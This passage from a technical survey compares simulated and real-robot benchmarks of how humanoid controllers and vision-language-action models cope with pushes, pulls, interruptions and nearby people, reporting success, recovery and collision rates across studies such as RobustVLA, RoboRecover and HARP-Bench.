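CompliantBot and ThorArena also reward opposite behavior. When CompliantBot's target force is zero, its training formula gives the original task no weight during the pull. ThorArena's FATS score gives half its weight to the moments of greatest force, so a robot that followed a person's pull would lose points just when yielding might be safest for that person. A high score therefore indicates good resistance, which is useful when a robot is holding hot coffee but can be dangerous if someone's fingers are trapped.

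ThorArena applies forces only to the hands, whereas people also push and grab the rest of the body. Carrying a load with a partner is the task closest to interference because another person supplies part of the force. The four controllers scored between 78 and 83 on this task, so it barely distinguishes them.

The absence of a VLA matters even more. The controller receives a complete motion that continues on schedule whatever happens to the robot, so it never has to detect that a cup has fallen or decide whether to reach for it again. FATS can show whether a robot held its pose through a pull, but not whether it can resume a task after a pull disrupts it.

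Yu and colleagues leave tests on physical robots to future work. Some evidence suggests that simulated rankings carry over to hardware. In *LocoManiLab*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran three learned policies on matching tasks in simulation and on a real G1, and the policies ranked in the same order by average success in both. That order did not hold for every task, each policy had only ten real trials per task, and nobody pushed the robot. Contact forces are often hard to simulate, so these results give only limited support to ThorArena's rankings.

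### Training for forces on the hands

Several other experiments support the idea that controllers cope better with forces when trained for them. *FALCON* (2025) trained a controller by applying three-dimensional forces to the robot's hands and gradually increasing them, within what the joints could bear. Thor extends this approach by using separate networks for the legs, waist and arms, and by rewarding the robot for leaning by the amount that balances the load.

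Li and colleagues tested Thor on a real G1. They measured how hard the robot could pull on a horizontal rope, then had an operator steer it through several tasks. They ran 20 trials per controller for each measurement. HEFT, one of the controllers they compared with Thor, was designed for carrying heavy loads.

| | Thor | FALCON | HEFT | SONIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak pull with both hands, walking backward | 168 N | 99 N | 92 N | 55 N |
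| Pushing a loaded wheelchair | 95% | 85% | 85% | 20% |
| Opening a fire door | 85% | 60% | 15% | 0% |

Thor's peak pull dropped from 168 newtons to 105 without the reward for leaning, and to 138 when one network, instead of two, controlled the legs and waist. These comparisons are more convincing than the ones between different systems because most of the training stayed the same.

Thor was much weaker when the robot stood still, managing 60 newtons backward and 35 forward. That is a concern for a robot working at a counter, where it is less likely to be stepping already. But these tests measure how hard a robot can pull on command, not how well it withstands an unexpected pull.

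*FAME* (Pudasaini, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to that situation by applying random forces to both hands of a simulated Unitree H12, a full-size humanoid, while it stood with its arms in one of five poses. Each hand received up to 20 newtons along each horizontal axis and 30 vertically. A trial succeeded if the robot stayed up for ten seconds.

A basic controller succeeded in 29% of trials. Training with varied arm poses raised this to 51%, and the full system, FAME, reached 74%. FAME adds a small network that summarizes the torso and arm joint angles and the force on each hand for the controller. The final gain therefore seems to come from giving the controller information about the force, not just from exposing it to more forces. On a real robot, FAME estimates the force on each hand from the joint torques that gravity does not account for, so it needs no sensors in the wrists.

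Even FAME's success depended heavily on the position of the robot's arms. It stayed up in 85% of trials with one arm forward and the other out to the side, but in only 50% with both arms partway out. A person could therefore make the robot fall more often by pulling when its arms were in a less stable position. The test on a real H12 was only a demonstration, in which FAME stood with a 30-newton load in its hands while the controller without force information fell.

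Harithas and colleagues trained their controller, BRACE, partly against forces and twists on the hands that came in pulses with gaps between them. The gaps matter because a robot leaning against a pull can topple when the person lets go. Harithas and colleagues report that BRACE increased success by an average of 18 percentage points and reduced drift across the floor by 40. BRACE also had to handle slopes, so the force training may not account for all of the improvement.

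### The same VLA on a different controller

A VLA will not necessarily complete more tasks with a controller that tracks better. ThorArena ranks TWIST2 above SONIC, but the VLA π0.5 succeeded more often with SONIC in HumanoidArena. HumanoidArena tested π0.5 and three other learned policies on both controllers, with 60 runs for each combination of task, policy and controller. The results that Wang and colleagues give for π0.5 on the seven tasks average to a success rate of 33% with TWIST2 and 51% with SONIC.

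The comparison is imperfect because π0.5 was trained separately for each controller, on demonstrations recorded with that controller, and because the tasks and measures differ. Still, a laboratory that chose its controller by FATS alone might have picked the one that worked worse with its VLA. The advantage also varied by task. π0.5 scored 2% with TWIST2 and 43% with SONIC on moving an object between two desks, but 27% with TWIST2 and 10% with SONIC on kicking a ball.

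Replacing the controller after training hurt performance far more. Average success across the four policies dropped by 36.0 percentage points when policies trained with SONIC ran on TWIST2, and by 39.9 points when policies trained with TWIST2 ran on SONIC. After training with TWIST2, π0.5 failed every run of all seven tasks on SONIC. Robots fell in only about 1% of the runs that switched from TWIST2 to SONIC, so most failures there happened without a fall.

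HumanoidArena changed the lighting, added distracting objects and varied the starting positions, but it included no pushes. Its results therefore don't show which pairing of controller and VLA would best withstand a shove. They do mean that a laboratory that upgrades its controller to improve balance has to test the VLA again, and probably retrain it.

LocoManiLab found a similar dependence with two VLAs and five controllers on simulated bathroom tasks. Success ranged from 5% to 79%, depending on the pairing and the kind of task. Wang and colleagues counted falls only in runs where the robot completed its task, and in the worst case it had fallen in about 23% of those runs. A benchmark that reports only task completion would record these unsafe runs as successes.

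## RobustVLA and RoboRecover: knocking a VLA off course

A controller can keep a robot on its feet and still leave its hand 20 centimeters from where the VLA's commands would have put it. Two studies on simulated arms test whether a VLA can still complete its task when things go wrong. In *RobustVLA*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) pushed an arm while a VLA was controlling it. In *RoboRecover*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) started each trial after the task had already gone wrong and measured how often the robot still finished it.

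### Seventeen disturbances, one of them a push

Guo and colleagues used LIBERO, a common set of simulated tasks in which one arm handles household objects, such as moving a bowl onto a plate. They tried 17 disturbances:

- Five corrupt the movements that the VLA requests: two kinds of random noise, a constant offset, jumps to an extreme value, and sudden spikes.
- Six spoil the camera images: noise, dead pixels, blur, color changes, rotation and shift.
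- Three reword the instruction, with synonyms, different grammar or distracting text.
- Three change the surroundings: irrelevant objects, different lighting, and an external force on the arm.

For the external force, the simulator applies an extra 200 newtons along one fixed axis for three to seven time steps, every 40 to 50 steps. At LIBERO's usual 20 steps per second, that is about a quarter-second push roughly every two seconds. Each push has an impulse of about 50 N·s, nearly twice that of the hardest hit Digit withstood, but the arm cannot topple because its base is fixed. Guo and colleagues do not specify where on the arm the force acts, and a push near the hand has far more leverage than one near the base.

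Guo and colleagues tested three VLAs. OpenVLA and π0-FAST produce movements piece by piece, as a language model produces words. π0, the predecessor of π0.5, starts from random numbers and refines them into a whole chunk of actions. π0 was the most robust, with an average success rate about 28 percentage points higher than OpenVLA's and 5 points higher than π0-FAST's. The table gives success rates before and after training with the method Guo and colleagues propose.

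| Disturbance | π0 | π0 after training | OpenVLA | OpenVLA after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External force | 37% | 41% | 15% | 18% |
| Requested movements (average of 5) | 44% | 53% | 18% | 25% |
| Camera images (average of 6) | 63% | 90% | 30% | 54% |
| Instruction (average of 3) | 81% | 88% | 55% | 66% |
| Irrelevant objects | 93% | 94% | 72% | 77% |
| Lighting | 94% | 96% | 64% | 65% |

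Without disturbances, π0 completed 96% of its tasks. The force reduced success more than any rewording of the instructions, and more than every camera problem except dead pixels, which cut success to 21%.

This ranking depends on how strong each disturbance was, and there is no natural way to compare the strength of a 200-newton force with that of a blurred image. Guo and colleagues partly dealt with this by expressing noise as a percentage of the largest allowed value. π0's success rate fell to 52% when errors in its movements reached 2.5% of that maximum, and to zero at 5%, while it tolerated much stronger noise in its images. This supports their conclusion that VLAs are most fragile to errors in their movements, but we can't infer from it how π0 would cope with a 50-newton push.

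### Training against the worst small error

The training method, also called RobustVLA, has one part for movements and one for inputs. For movements, the training program looks for the small change $\delta$ to a demonstrated chunk of actions $A$ that the model would match worst. It then trains the model on the original and the altered version together:

$$\min_\theta \Big[\, L_\theta(A) + \max_{|\delta|\le 0.03} L_\theta(A+\delta) \Big]$$

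Here $L_\theta$ is the model's prediction error, and movements are scaled from −1 to 1. The program distorts the input images or instruction and trains the model to produce the same movements. A selection algorithm favors whichever distortion currently raises the error most.

Average success for π0 across all 17 disturbances rose from 62.6% to 76.6%, but most of the gain came from camera disturbances. Under external force, success rose by only 3.7 points for π0 and 3.2 for OpenVLA. The training included no external forces, so Guo and colleagues count this as generalization to a new disturbance. The evidence is thin because the gains are small and the paper gives no margin of error for them. A simpler version of the training, which distorted inputs at random, lowered success under force to 32%.

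The gain may be small because the method changes the movement the model should produce but not the image, so the model never trains on a picture of an arm pushed out of place.

The researchers also ran tests on a real arm, using four tasks with 25 demonstrations of each. They added a neon light and stray objects, disturbed the motor calibration, interfered with the communication line and gave garbled spoken instructions. RobustVLA beat π0 by 65.6 points. The researchers left out external forces because these "could physically damage the robot".

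That is a reasonable worry at 200 newtons. But it means that pushing was tested only in simulation, where the result was weak, and that the impressive hardware result is not evidence about pushing. A lighter push from a padded machine, like those researchers have used on whole humanoids, might have filled this gap. The simulated movement errors are no substitute for pushing a real robot. *Taming VLAs under Robot Execution Errors* (2026) points out that real deviations depend on the robot's position and recent motion, which the synthetic noise in existing tests does not model.

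### Starting from the middle of a mistake

RoboRecover contains 2,000 scenarios, half in LIBERO and half in RoboTwin, a simulator for two-armed tasks. On each platform, 800 are for training and 200 for testing. Each scenario is a moment when something has gone wrong but the robot could still complete the task. Li and colleagues created these moments in three ways.

Some scenarios are natural failures, which robot models reached without outside interference. Others come from noise. During the first 150 steps of a task, the simulator adds a random number between −1 and 1 to the hand's movement in each of three directions, then stops and lets the model continue. For the rest, a person steers the simulated arm into trouble with a 3D mouse, then finishes the task to prove it's possible. All the RoboTwin scenarios are natural failures. The LIBERO test set has 127 scenarios from noise, 42 from natural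 failures and 31 from people.

Three annotators watched each recording and marked the point at which the robot went off course and stayed off course. They discarded cases from the first two sources in which the model later recovered. Li and colleagues then had four models attempt each scenario five times, and kept it only if between 2 and 18 of the 20 attempts succeeded. Removing the easiest and hardest scenarios makes the test good at separating models, but it also means that a score is not the chance of recovering from a random disturbance.

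In a trial, the simulator replays the recorded movements up to the marked point and hands control to the model under test, with the original instruction and a full allowance of steps. Every model therefore starts from the same situation. The recovery score averages the success rate over all $N$ scenarios:

$$\text{recovery score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\text{successes in scenario } i}{\text{attempts at scenario } i}$$

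Li and colleagues tested six models per platform. Fast-WAM, Cosmos-Policy and LingBot-VA are world-action models, which build on video prediction, and the others are VLAs.

| Platform | Model | Success from a normal start | Recovery score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | π0.5 | 94.2% | 64.4% |
| LIBERO | Fast-WAM | 96.8% | 54.0% |
| LIBERO | Cosmos-Policy | 97.8% | 52.1% |
| LIBERO | UnifoLM | 98.8% | 48.0% |
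| LIBERO | Being-H0.5 | 91.7% | 46.8% |
| LIBERO | π0 | 85.2% | 37.8% |
| RoboTwin | LingBot-VA | 83.8% | 59.5% |
| RoboTwin | X-VLA | 54.3% | 49.8% |
| RoboTwin | Fast-WAM | 81.0% | 49.3% |
| RoboTwin | LingBot-VLA | 64.3% | 43.2% |
| RoboTwin | SmolVLA | 42.7% | 33.0% |
| RoboTwin | π0.5 | 34.5% | 32.6% |

UnifoLM almost always succeeded from a normal start but recovered in fewer than half the scenarios. On LIBERO, π0.5 is fairly clearly first and π0 last, but the four models in between scored so closely that their order may be due to chance. In a smaller trial, a person controlling the robot remotely completed 82% of 50 LIBERO scenarios, so most of these situations were recoverable.

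The RoboTwin ranking is biased because its scenarios come from the failures of four of the six models. Each of those four recovered from only 15–20% of its own failures, while the best of the other models recovered from 58–70% of the same cases. SmolVLA's failures supplied 83 of the 200 scenarios. Fast-WAM and LingBot-VA supplied none, which helped them in the ranking. A test of interference should create its disturbances independently of the models it compares.

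The noise scenarios are the closest to a shove. Every LIBERO model except π0.5 scored 10 to 22 points lower on them than on natural failures. The models also struggled when the scene had changed and the robot still had to reach its object. π0.5 recovered in 50% of those cases, and the others in 12–37%.

The score records only whether the robot eventually completed the task. *Is Success All You Need?* (2026) describes a simulated arm that dropped a bowl, picked it up again and was counted as a success. Dropping an empty bowl is harmless, but dropping a full cup of coffee would spill it.

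### Why a displaced arm gets lost

Most VLAs learn by imitating demonstrations in which the work usually goes smoothly, so their training data includes few images of an arm pushed sideways or a gripper closed on nothing. The model therefore has few relevant examples to learn from for these situations, and a poor action takes the robot even further from those in the demonstrations.

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, cite a classic result that this kind of loss can grow with the square of the task's length. A simplified version of the argument is short. Suppose a task takes $T$ steps, and at each step the robot has a small chance $\varepsilon$ of a mistake that takes it into unfamiliar territory. If it never finds its way back, it loses every remaining step, so the expected loss is about

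$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon\,(T-t)\;\approx\;\tfrac{1}{2}\,\varepsilon\,T^2$$

If the robot can recover within $k$ steps, the loss is only about $\varepsilon k T$. In a task of $T = 200$ steps with a chance $\varepsilon = 0.1\%$ of a mistake at each, a robot that cannot recover loses about 20 steps on average, while one that recovers in $k = 10$ steps loses about two.

A push makes the first mistake certain, so a robot that cannot recover fails from then on, however small $\varepsilon$ is. This would explain how a model like UnifoLM can be nearly flawless when left alone and still do badly from a displaced position, since high accuracy helps mostly by keeping the robot from needing to recover.

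### Practicing the way back

If the problem is missing experience, training can supply it. Liu and colleagues compared two ways of training OpenVLA to pick up and place objects with a simulated arm. One version learned to imitate 16,000 demonstrations from a motion-planning program. The other trained briefly on 140 demonstrations and then practiced by trial and error, with a small reward for holding the right object and a larger one for placing it. The arm makes many mistakes during practice, and it gets the reward only if it recovers from them.

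| Test | Imitation | Trial and error |
|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | 78.1% | 93.8% |
| Arm starts in an unfamiliar pose | 33.9% | 79.7% |
| Object jumps to a new place during the task | 28.6% | 74.5% |

The imitating model tended to carry on as if nothing had changed. More of the same demonstrations are unlikely to fix this, because its success on ordinary tasks and on new objects and tables had already leveled off at about 16,000 demonstrations, in tests that went up to 64,000. The comparison somewhat favors trial and error, because the demonstrations came from a motion planner, which never fumbles as human demonstrators sometimes do. The object also jumped instantly in simulation, with no force on the arm.

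Demonstrations of recovery can work too, and here there is evidence from hardware. Liufu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *RePO-VLA*, trained π0.5 to control two real arms. Besides 200 ordinary demonstrations per task, they recorded 50 in which an operator put the robot into a bad position and steered it back to success. In disturbed trials, a person interfered once, at a stage fixed in advance, by moving the object, obstructing the arms or forcing the object to slip. For pouring water and folding a towel, they then doubled and quadrupled the recovery data:

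| Average success on the two tasks | Ordinary demonstrations only | With recovery data | Twice as much | Four times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | 35% | 40% | 70% | 80% |
| A person interferes once | 20% | 30% | 65% | 75% |

Each figure comes from 20 trials, so the rise from 20% to 75% means 15 successes instead of 4. Undisturbed success also rose by 45 points, which suggests that much of the gain came from a better model overall. But the drop in success caused by interference also shrank, from 15 points to 5, even though success rates had more than doubled.

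Adding whole recordings to the training data, mistakes included, cut undisturbed success at folding the towel from 40% to zero, because the model learned to imitate the errors too. RePO-VLA labels the movements that lead into trouble as low in value and the corrections as high, then conditions the model on high value at run time. With four times the recovery data, towel folding under interference succeeded in 70% of trials with these labels and 20% without them. A rival labeling method, RECAP, came close on the two tasks with twice the data (60% against 65%), so the exact labeling method may matter less than having labeled recoveries at all.

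RoboRecover tested a related idea and found a smaller effect. Li and colleagues trained a separate controller on successful recoveries by other models and let it take over for 30 steps, which raised π0.5's recovery score from 64.4% to 71.2%. Starting the takeover 30 steps before the marked point raised the score to 74.0%, but this requires rewinding events, which is possible only in simulation.

A model may also learn only the recoveries it has practiced. Liufu and colleagues say that their method covers only the kinds of failure they observed. To avoid overlap between training and testing, *CARE* (2026) trains on deviations spread evenly across a set range, then tests on new ones chosen to match how the model tends to fail at each stage of the task.

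### When the person does not let go

In RoboRecover, the disturbance ends before the trial begins. The scene then stays still until the model acts, and the model has its full allowance of steps to recover. A person who keeps hold of the arm gives it no such undisturbed period. Even if the VLA commands the right movement, the arm will not make it. A model that uses only the current image then receives nearly the same image again and will probably repeat the command. None of the recovery training described above includes a sustained hold, and a model trained to resume its task as fast as possible could pull against the person.

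Repeated pushes can defeat a robot that could handle each push alone. If it needs three seconds to recover and someone pushes it every two, it may never finish recovering. The force in RobustVLA repeats about every two seconds, which may be one reason success was so low. Guo and colleagues did not run a comparison with only one push.

People also react to what the robot is doing. They can wait to push until the hand is about to close on the cup, or take the cup away, which is the kind of interference HARP-Bench tests. On RoboTwin, LingBot-VA recovered in 86% of cases when the arm was badly positioned while approaching an object, but in 22% when it was placing one. A person who learned this would push during placement. A scripted test could at least time its pushes by the model's progress, much as Jiang and colleagues cut camera feeds at 30–60% of each model's normal completion time.

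### From a fixed arm to a robot on two legs

The explanation based on unfamiliar states should also apply to humanoids, probably even more strongly. Pushing a fixed arm moves its hand, but the table stays in the same place relative to the robot's base. If a push makes a humanoid step, its camera view, distance to the table and whole-body posture all change together. Recovery data for a humanoid would have to include examples where the robot is standing in the wrong place, as well as ones where its reach is off.

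The success rates do not carry over to humanoids. Even between the two simulators, π0.5 fell from the best recovery score to the worst in RoboTwin, partly because the version trained for RoboTwin performed poorly from a normal start. An arm can also freeze safely while the model computes its next action, but a humanoid has to keep balancing, and a fall ends the attempt. Neither RobustVLA nor RoboRecover can register a fall, and neither includes a person the arm could hit as it swings back toward its task.

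These studies leave out a humanoid's whole-body controller. In the G1 pulling experiment by Parsuram and colleagues, the yielding controller rescued many trials without extra training of the VLA. A good controller may return the robot to a posture covered by the VLA's training before the VLA has to handle anything unfamiliar. Training the VLA to recover would then matter most for changes the controller cannot undo, such as a dropped cup or a table now half a meter further away.

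## HARP-Bench: people who take or occupy the robot's objects

*HARP-Bench* (Zhou, Zong and colleagues, 2026) is a simulated benchmark in which a robot works at a table next to an avatar, an animated human figure that sometimes picks up the object the robot is reaching for. The avatar is there for the whole task, whereas in RoboRecover nobody disturbs the scene once the model takes over. The avatar interferes only with the objects and the space around them, and never pushes or holds the robot.

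### Four kinds of human activity

The benchmark has 37 tasks, which Zhou and colleagues sort by how the avatar changes the robot's job:

| Condition | Tasks | What the avatar does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cueing | 7 | Shows by its actions what the robot should do | Drinks from a cup, so the robot should pour water into it |
| Contribution | 10 | Does part of the work | Puts one shoe in the box and leaves the other |
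| Interruption | 10 | Picks up an object the robot needs, then returns it | Inspects a bowl while the robot is stacking bowls |
| Co-presence | 10 | Does unrelated work nearby | Works at the same table |

The last three conditions use the same ten activities, such as stacking bowls and putting bread in a basket, so a difference in results between interruption and co-presence comes mostly from what the avatar does. Interruption is the closest of the four conditions to deliberate interference. The avatar is only inspecting the object, but the robot faces the same problem as when someone takes its cup on purpose.

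### One interruption, step by step

In the bowl-stacking task, an interruption runs like this:

1. The robot starts stacking three bowls as usual.
2. The simulator tracks the position of the gripper. When the robot is about to carry out a relevant step, the avatar reaches for one of the bowls.
3. At a marked frame of the avatar's motion, the simulator attaches the bowl to its hand, and the bowl then moves with the hand.
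4. The avatar inspects the bowl. The robot has to back away and wait.
5. At a later frame, the simulator detaches the bowl, which may now be in a different place.
6. The robot has to find the bowl again and finish the stack.

Tying the interruption to the gripper makes it happen at an awkward moment, which a random timer would often miss. Waiting is also hard for a VLA that has no memory of the bowl being on the table.

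### Success and three measures of safety

A run succeeds if the robot completes the task without touching the avatar. A single touch makes the run a failure, even if the robot stacks every bowl.

The three safety measures use $d_{i,t}$, the shortest distance between the robot and the avatar's body at step $t$ of run $i$. The collision rate is the share of the $N$ runs in which the two touch. The other two are

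$$\text{minimum distance} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_t d_{i,t}$$

$$\text{violation rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\text{steps of run } i \text{ with } d_{i,t}<10\text{ cm}}{\text{all steps of run } i}$$

Zhou and colleagues chose the 10-centimeter threshold themselves, taking inspiration from ISO/TS 15066. The threshold does not increase with the robot's speed, and they do not present it as a safe distance. Some cueing tasks require the robot to take an object from the avatar's hand, so being close is not always a fault.

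### Results by condition

Zhou and colleagues tested four learned models: π0, the compact VLA SmolVLA, and two models without a VLA's pretraining, ACT and Diffusion Policy. They trained each model on 300 demonstrations per task and then tested it 100 times on every task.

They also wrote two expert programs, which receive the exact positions of all objects and use the same grasps and motion planner. One also receives the avatar's pose, the start and end of each event, and the resulting subgoal. The table gives success rates.

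| | Cueing | Contribution | Interruption | Co-presence | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert informed about the person | 99% | 99% | 100% | 98% | 99% |
| Expert not informed | 38% | 54% | 0% | 97% | 48% |
| π0 | 16% | 16% | 9% | 31% | 19% |
| ACT | 11% | 4% | 9% | 18% | 10% |
| Diffusion Policy | 17% | 4% | 6% | 13% | 9% |
| SmolVLA | 11% | 1% | 3% | 9% | 6% |

The uninformed expert handles objects almost perfectly with a person nearby but fails practically every interrupted run. It always has the bowl's position, even when the avatar is holding it, but has no information that a person has taken the bowl and that it should wait. Some of the drop may be due to the program's design, since a program that paused whenever an object left the table unexpectedly would probably do better.

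π0 fell from 31% with a person nearby to 9% under interruption. On stacking bowls it dropped from 93% to 32%, and on putting food in a skillet from 56% to 6%. ACT's 9% is less impressive than it looks, because more than half of it comes from the skillet task, where it succeeded in 51% of runs. On the other nine tasks, π0 averaged 10% and ACT 4%.

A separate experiment on 25 tasks includes undisturbed trials, which these results lack. Zhou and colleagues trained two ACT policies for each task, one on demonstrations of the robot working alone and one on demonstrations that included the matching human activity.

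| Training demonstrations | Undisturbed | Contribution | Interruption | Co-presence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot alone | 42% | 10% | 5% | 14% |
| With the matching human activity | 41% | 18% | 8% | 19% |

A person working nearby cut success by two thirds for the version trained on the robot alone. Training on matching demonstrations raised success in all three conditions, but success under interruption was still only a fifth of the undisturbed rate.

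### The more successful model hits people more often

π0 has the highest success rate of the learned models, but it collides with the avatar twice as often as ACT:

| | Success | Collision rate | Average minimum distance | Time within 10 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert informed about the person | 99% | 0% | 15.8 cm | 5.7% |
| Expert not informed | 48% | 29.9% | 12.6 cm | 9.4% |
| π0 | 19% | 20.7% | 9.5 cm | 8.8% |
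| ACT | 10% | 10.2% | 13.3 cm | 8.0% |
| Diffusion Policy | 9% | 17.4% | 12.0 cm | 9.5% |
| SmolVLA | 6% | 21.4% | 10.4 cm | 9.3% |

Both π0 and ACT have about one collision for every success. ACT may look safer partly because it less often gets far enough into a task to encounter the avatar's hand. The uninformed expert has the highest collision rate, presumably because it reliably reaches for the same object as the avatar. But less successful models don't always collide less, since SmolVLA has the lowest success rate of the models and collides about as often as π0.

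The collision rates cover all 37 tasks together, so they do not show how often π0 hits a person who has just taken its object. A light brush also counts the same as a hard blow.

Zhou and colleagues sorted the learned models' failures in simulation by their main cause. Failed handling or failed recovery accounted for 60–66%, and collisions for 22–27%. The third category covers errors of intent, such as choosing the wrong object or ignoring a cue. The largest category combines robots that could never stack bowls with robots that can but fail to recover after someone moves one. The collision range also fits some models better than others. π0's success and collision rates imply that about 26% of its failures involved a collision, but for ACT the figure can be at most 11%.

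### Thirty trials on a real arm

Zhou and colleagues ran the hardware study on an xArm tabletop arm, which had to put objects from the table into a bin. They trained ACT entirely on simulated demonstrations and ran 30 trials per setting. In contribution trials, a person threw one of the objects into the bin. In interruption trials, the person inspected or held an object that the robot needed.

| Simulated training | Undisturbed | Contribution | Interruption |
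|---|---|---|---|
| Robot alone | 40% | 13% | 0% |
| With the matching human activity | not tested | 33% | 0% |

Training on simulated contributions clearly helped, but training on simulated interruptions produced no successes in 30 trials, though that is too few to rule out a small chance of success. ACT may have had little skill to transfer, since it completed this task in only 1% of interrupted runs in the 37-task simulation, so the gap between simulation and reality may not be the main reason for the failures. π0 succeeded in 16% of those runs, but Zhou and colleagues did not test it on the real arm. They also did not measure the distance between the arm and the person, so the study provides no evidence about safety.

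### Stronger models, and an arm that waits

The models' low skill limits what HARP-Bench can show about disturbances, because a success rate of 31% with a person just nearby leaves little room for a further drop. The models are also small or old by late 2026 standards. Chen, Zong and colleagues (2026), whose team overlaps with HARP-Bench's, tested stronger ones in *Tripwire*. Their benchmark, RoboHD, has 168 simulated kitchen scenes in which an arm on a mobile base works around an avatar. The avatar may block the robot's route, move an object, change the state of something like a fridge door, or work nearby. Any contact counts as failure.

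Even the strongest model, Xiaomi-Robotics-1, succeeded in 61.9% of scenes without the avatar but only 20.8% with it, and it touched the avatar in about half of its runs. It did worst when the avatar moved an object, succeeding in 3 of 42 scenes.

Chen and colleagues also ran π0.5 on a real xArm. The arm had to hang up a mug or a towel while a person either blocked it or took the object away and later returned it. The researchers then added a monitor, for which an AI agent writes a short program. The program uses a small VLM to check the camera images about four times a second, and it stops the arm when, for example, a hand comes close. The agent then decides whether to wait, move the arm or resume the task.

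| | Undisturbed | Person interferes |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 12 of 20 | 1 of 40 |
| π0.5 with the monitor | 13 of 20 | 25 of 40 |

With the monitor, interference barely reduced performance. π0.5 could already hang up the mug, but without the monitor it did not stop and wait for the person to finish. The person in every trial was one of the researchers, and results might differ with someone less cooperative.

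Waiting too much can also keep a robot from finishing its task. In the simulated kitchen, a fixed rule that froze the robot whenever the avatar was within 60 centimeters gave the best safety score, with no contact in 86% of scenes, but a success rate of only 16%. When the agent could rewrite its rule as events unfolded, 81% of scenes had no contact and the success rate was 39%. Chen and colleagues calculated safety only over scenes that at least one of the compared methods could solve without the avatar. This keeps a model from earning credit for safety in scenes where it never gets near the person. The same correction would make HARP-Bench's collision rates easier to interpret.

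### HRIBench: acting at the right moment

*HRIBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests similar situations but focuses more on timing and cooperation. A simulated arm performs 13 tasks with a person in one of three roles. An instructor shows the robot what to do, for example by pointing. A collaborator shares the work, as in a handover. An intruder disrupts the task.

Each task has a script that specifies the person's role, the goal, the order and timing of events, the range of human movements, and the conditions for success. Software generated 2,000 human and robot movement sequences from such scripts, and 786 passed automatic and manual checks. The benchmark scores whether the robot succeeds, how fast it responds, how well it synchronizes its actions with the person's, and whether it follows the required order.

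| Role | Success: GR00T N1.5 | Success: π0.5 | Success: ACT | Synchronization (best model) | Safety (best model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructor | 53% | 53% | 43% | 0.46 | 0.99 |
| Collaborator | 50% | 46% | 37% | 0.39 | 1.00 |
| Intruder | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.28 | 0.74 |

All three models got perfect scores for step order on the intruder tasks but failed 90% of the runs. Liu and colleagues explain that the models often continue with the original plan after the person has disrupted it, so they do the planned steps in the right order even though those steps no longer work. Each model's 10% success rate probably represents 3 successes in 30 runs, which is too few to rank the models. The safety score combines avoiding collisions, recovering from disruptions and recognizing contradictory instructions, so a score of 0.74 does not mean that the robot hit someone in 26% of runs.

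HRIBench uses a fixed schedule for each intrusion, whereas HARP-Bench can trigger it based on the gripper's position. With a fixed schedule, every model faces the same human movements, but a slow model may still be approaching the object when a fast one is already holding it. Triggering by position interrupts each model at the same stage of the task, which is closer to how someone trying to interfere would act.

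Liu and colleagues trained GR00T N1.5 on 20 real demonstrations for each of three tasks and tested it on a real SO-100, a small low-cost arm. It succeeded in 3 of 30 trials, and in 13 of 30 when they first trained it on matching simulated data. On the intruder task, successes rose from 0 to 4 out of 10. By contrast, transfer failed in HARP-Bench, where the model had no real demonstrations. The model, arm and task also differed, so the real demonstrations are only one possible explanation for the difference. Liu and colleagues did not compare their simulated interactions with an equal amount of ordinary simulated data, which might have helped too.

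### LIBERO-Safety: keeping clear of a hand

*LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds safety rules to LIBERO, the set of simulated household tasks that RobustVLA also used. Two of its five task groups involve people. In one, the robot interacts with a simulated human, and in the other, it has to work around a human hand holding an object in midair. Breaking a safety rule ends the run as a failure.

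Each group has three levels. In the hand avoidance group, the hand and its object do not move at the first level and move along a line or circle at the second. The third level uses combinations of hands and objects that were not in the robot's training data. In the interaction group, the second level shifts the positions of the human and objects, and the third rewords the instruction. The table gives success rates for three of the eight VLAs.

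| | Interaction: normal | Interaction: shifted | Interaction: reworded | Hand: still | Hand: moving | Hand: unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 85% | 89% | 83% | 55% | 59% | 51% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 75% | 85% | 73% | 51% | 55% | 50% |
| π0 | 26% | 30% | 21% | 3% | 5% | 1% |

π0.5 did far better than π0, the best learned model in HARP-Bench, which is another reason to think that HARP-Bench's scores are lower than a current model would get.

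Moving hands were no harder to avoid than still ones. That would be surprising with real people, but these hands follow a regular path that doesn't respond to the robot, and the training data included moving hands. A hand that darts toward the gripper would be much harder to avoid.

π0.5 collided much less often after training on collision-free demonstrations. Without any training on these tasks, it collided in 75.7% of runs. After training on demonstrations without obstacles, it still collided in 60.3%. With 500 collision-free demonstrations per task, it collided in 10% of runs with unfamiliar hands. The first two figures may come from other tasks, so they are only roughly comparable with the third. With only 50 collision-free demonstrations per task, the rate was 12.7%, so the kind of demonstration seems to matter more than the number.

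Even the fully trained π0.5 failed without a collision in nearly 40% of the unfamiliar-hand runs. Cui and colleagues report that, across the benchmark, robots that failed this way tended to freeze, swing back and forth until time ran out, or reach for the wrong object.

They also built a filter that changes a VLA's planned movements as little as possible while keeping the robot away from obstacles. If $h$ is the robot's distance from the nearest obstacle minus a required margin, the filter aims for

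$$h_{t+1} \ge (1-\gamma)\,h_t$$

at each step. With $\gamma = 0.2$, for example, the robot may use up at most a fifth of its remaining room per step, so it slows down as it gets closer. On a real arm, the filter steered π0 around a bottle that it otherwise knocked over. Cui and colleagues showed this for one task and no people. A reaching hand would be a harder case, because it shrinks $h$ from the other side and the robot might have to retreat.

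### Polite avatars and missing contact

The avatar in HARP-Bench always gives the object back, so waiting is always the right response to an interruption. A robot that learned always to wait would stand at the table indefinitely if someone walked off with its cup. RoboHD's avatar also gives way: when it blocks the robot's route, it steps aside once the robot comes within half a meter. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that scripted events leave out the way people and robots keep adjusting to each other. A person trying to make the robot fail could return the bowl and take it again as soon as the gripper came back.

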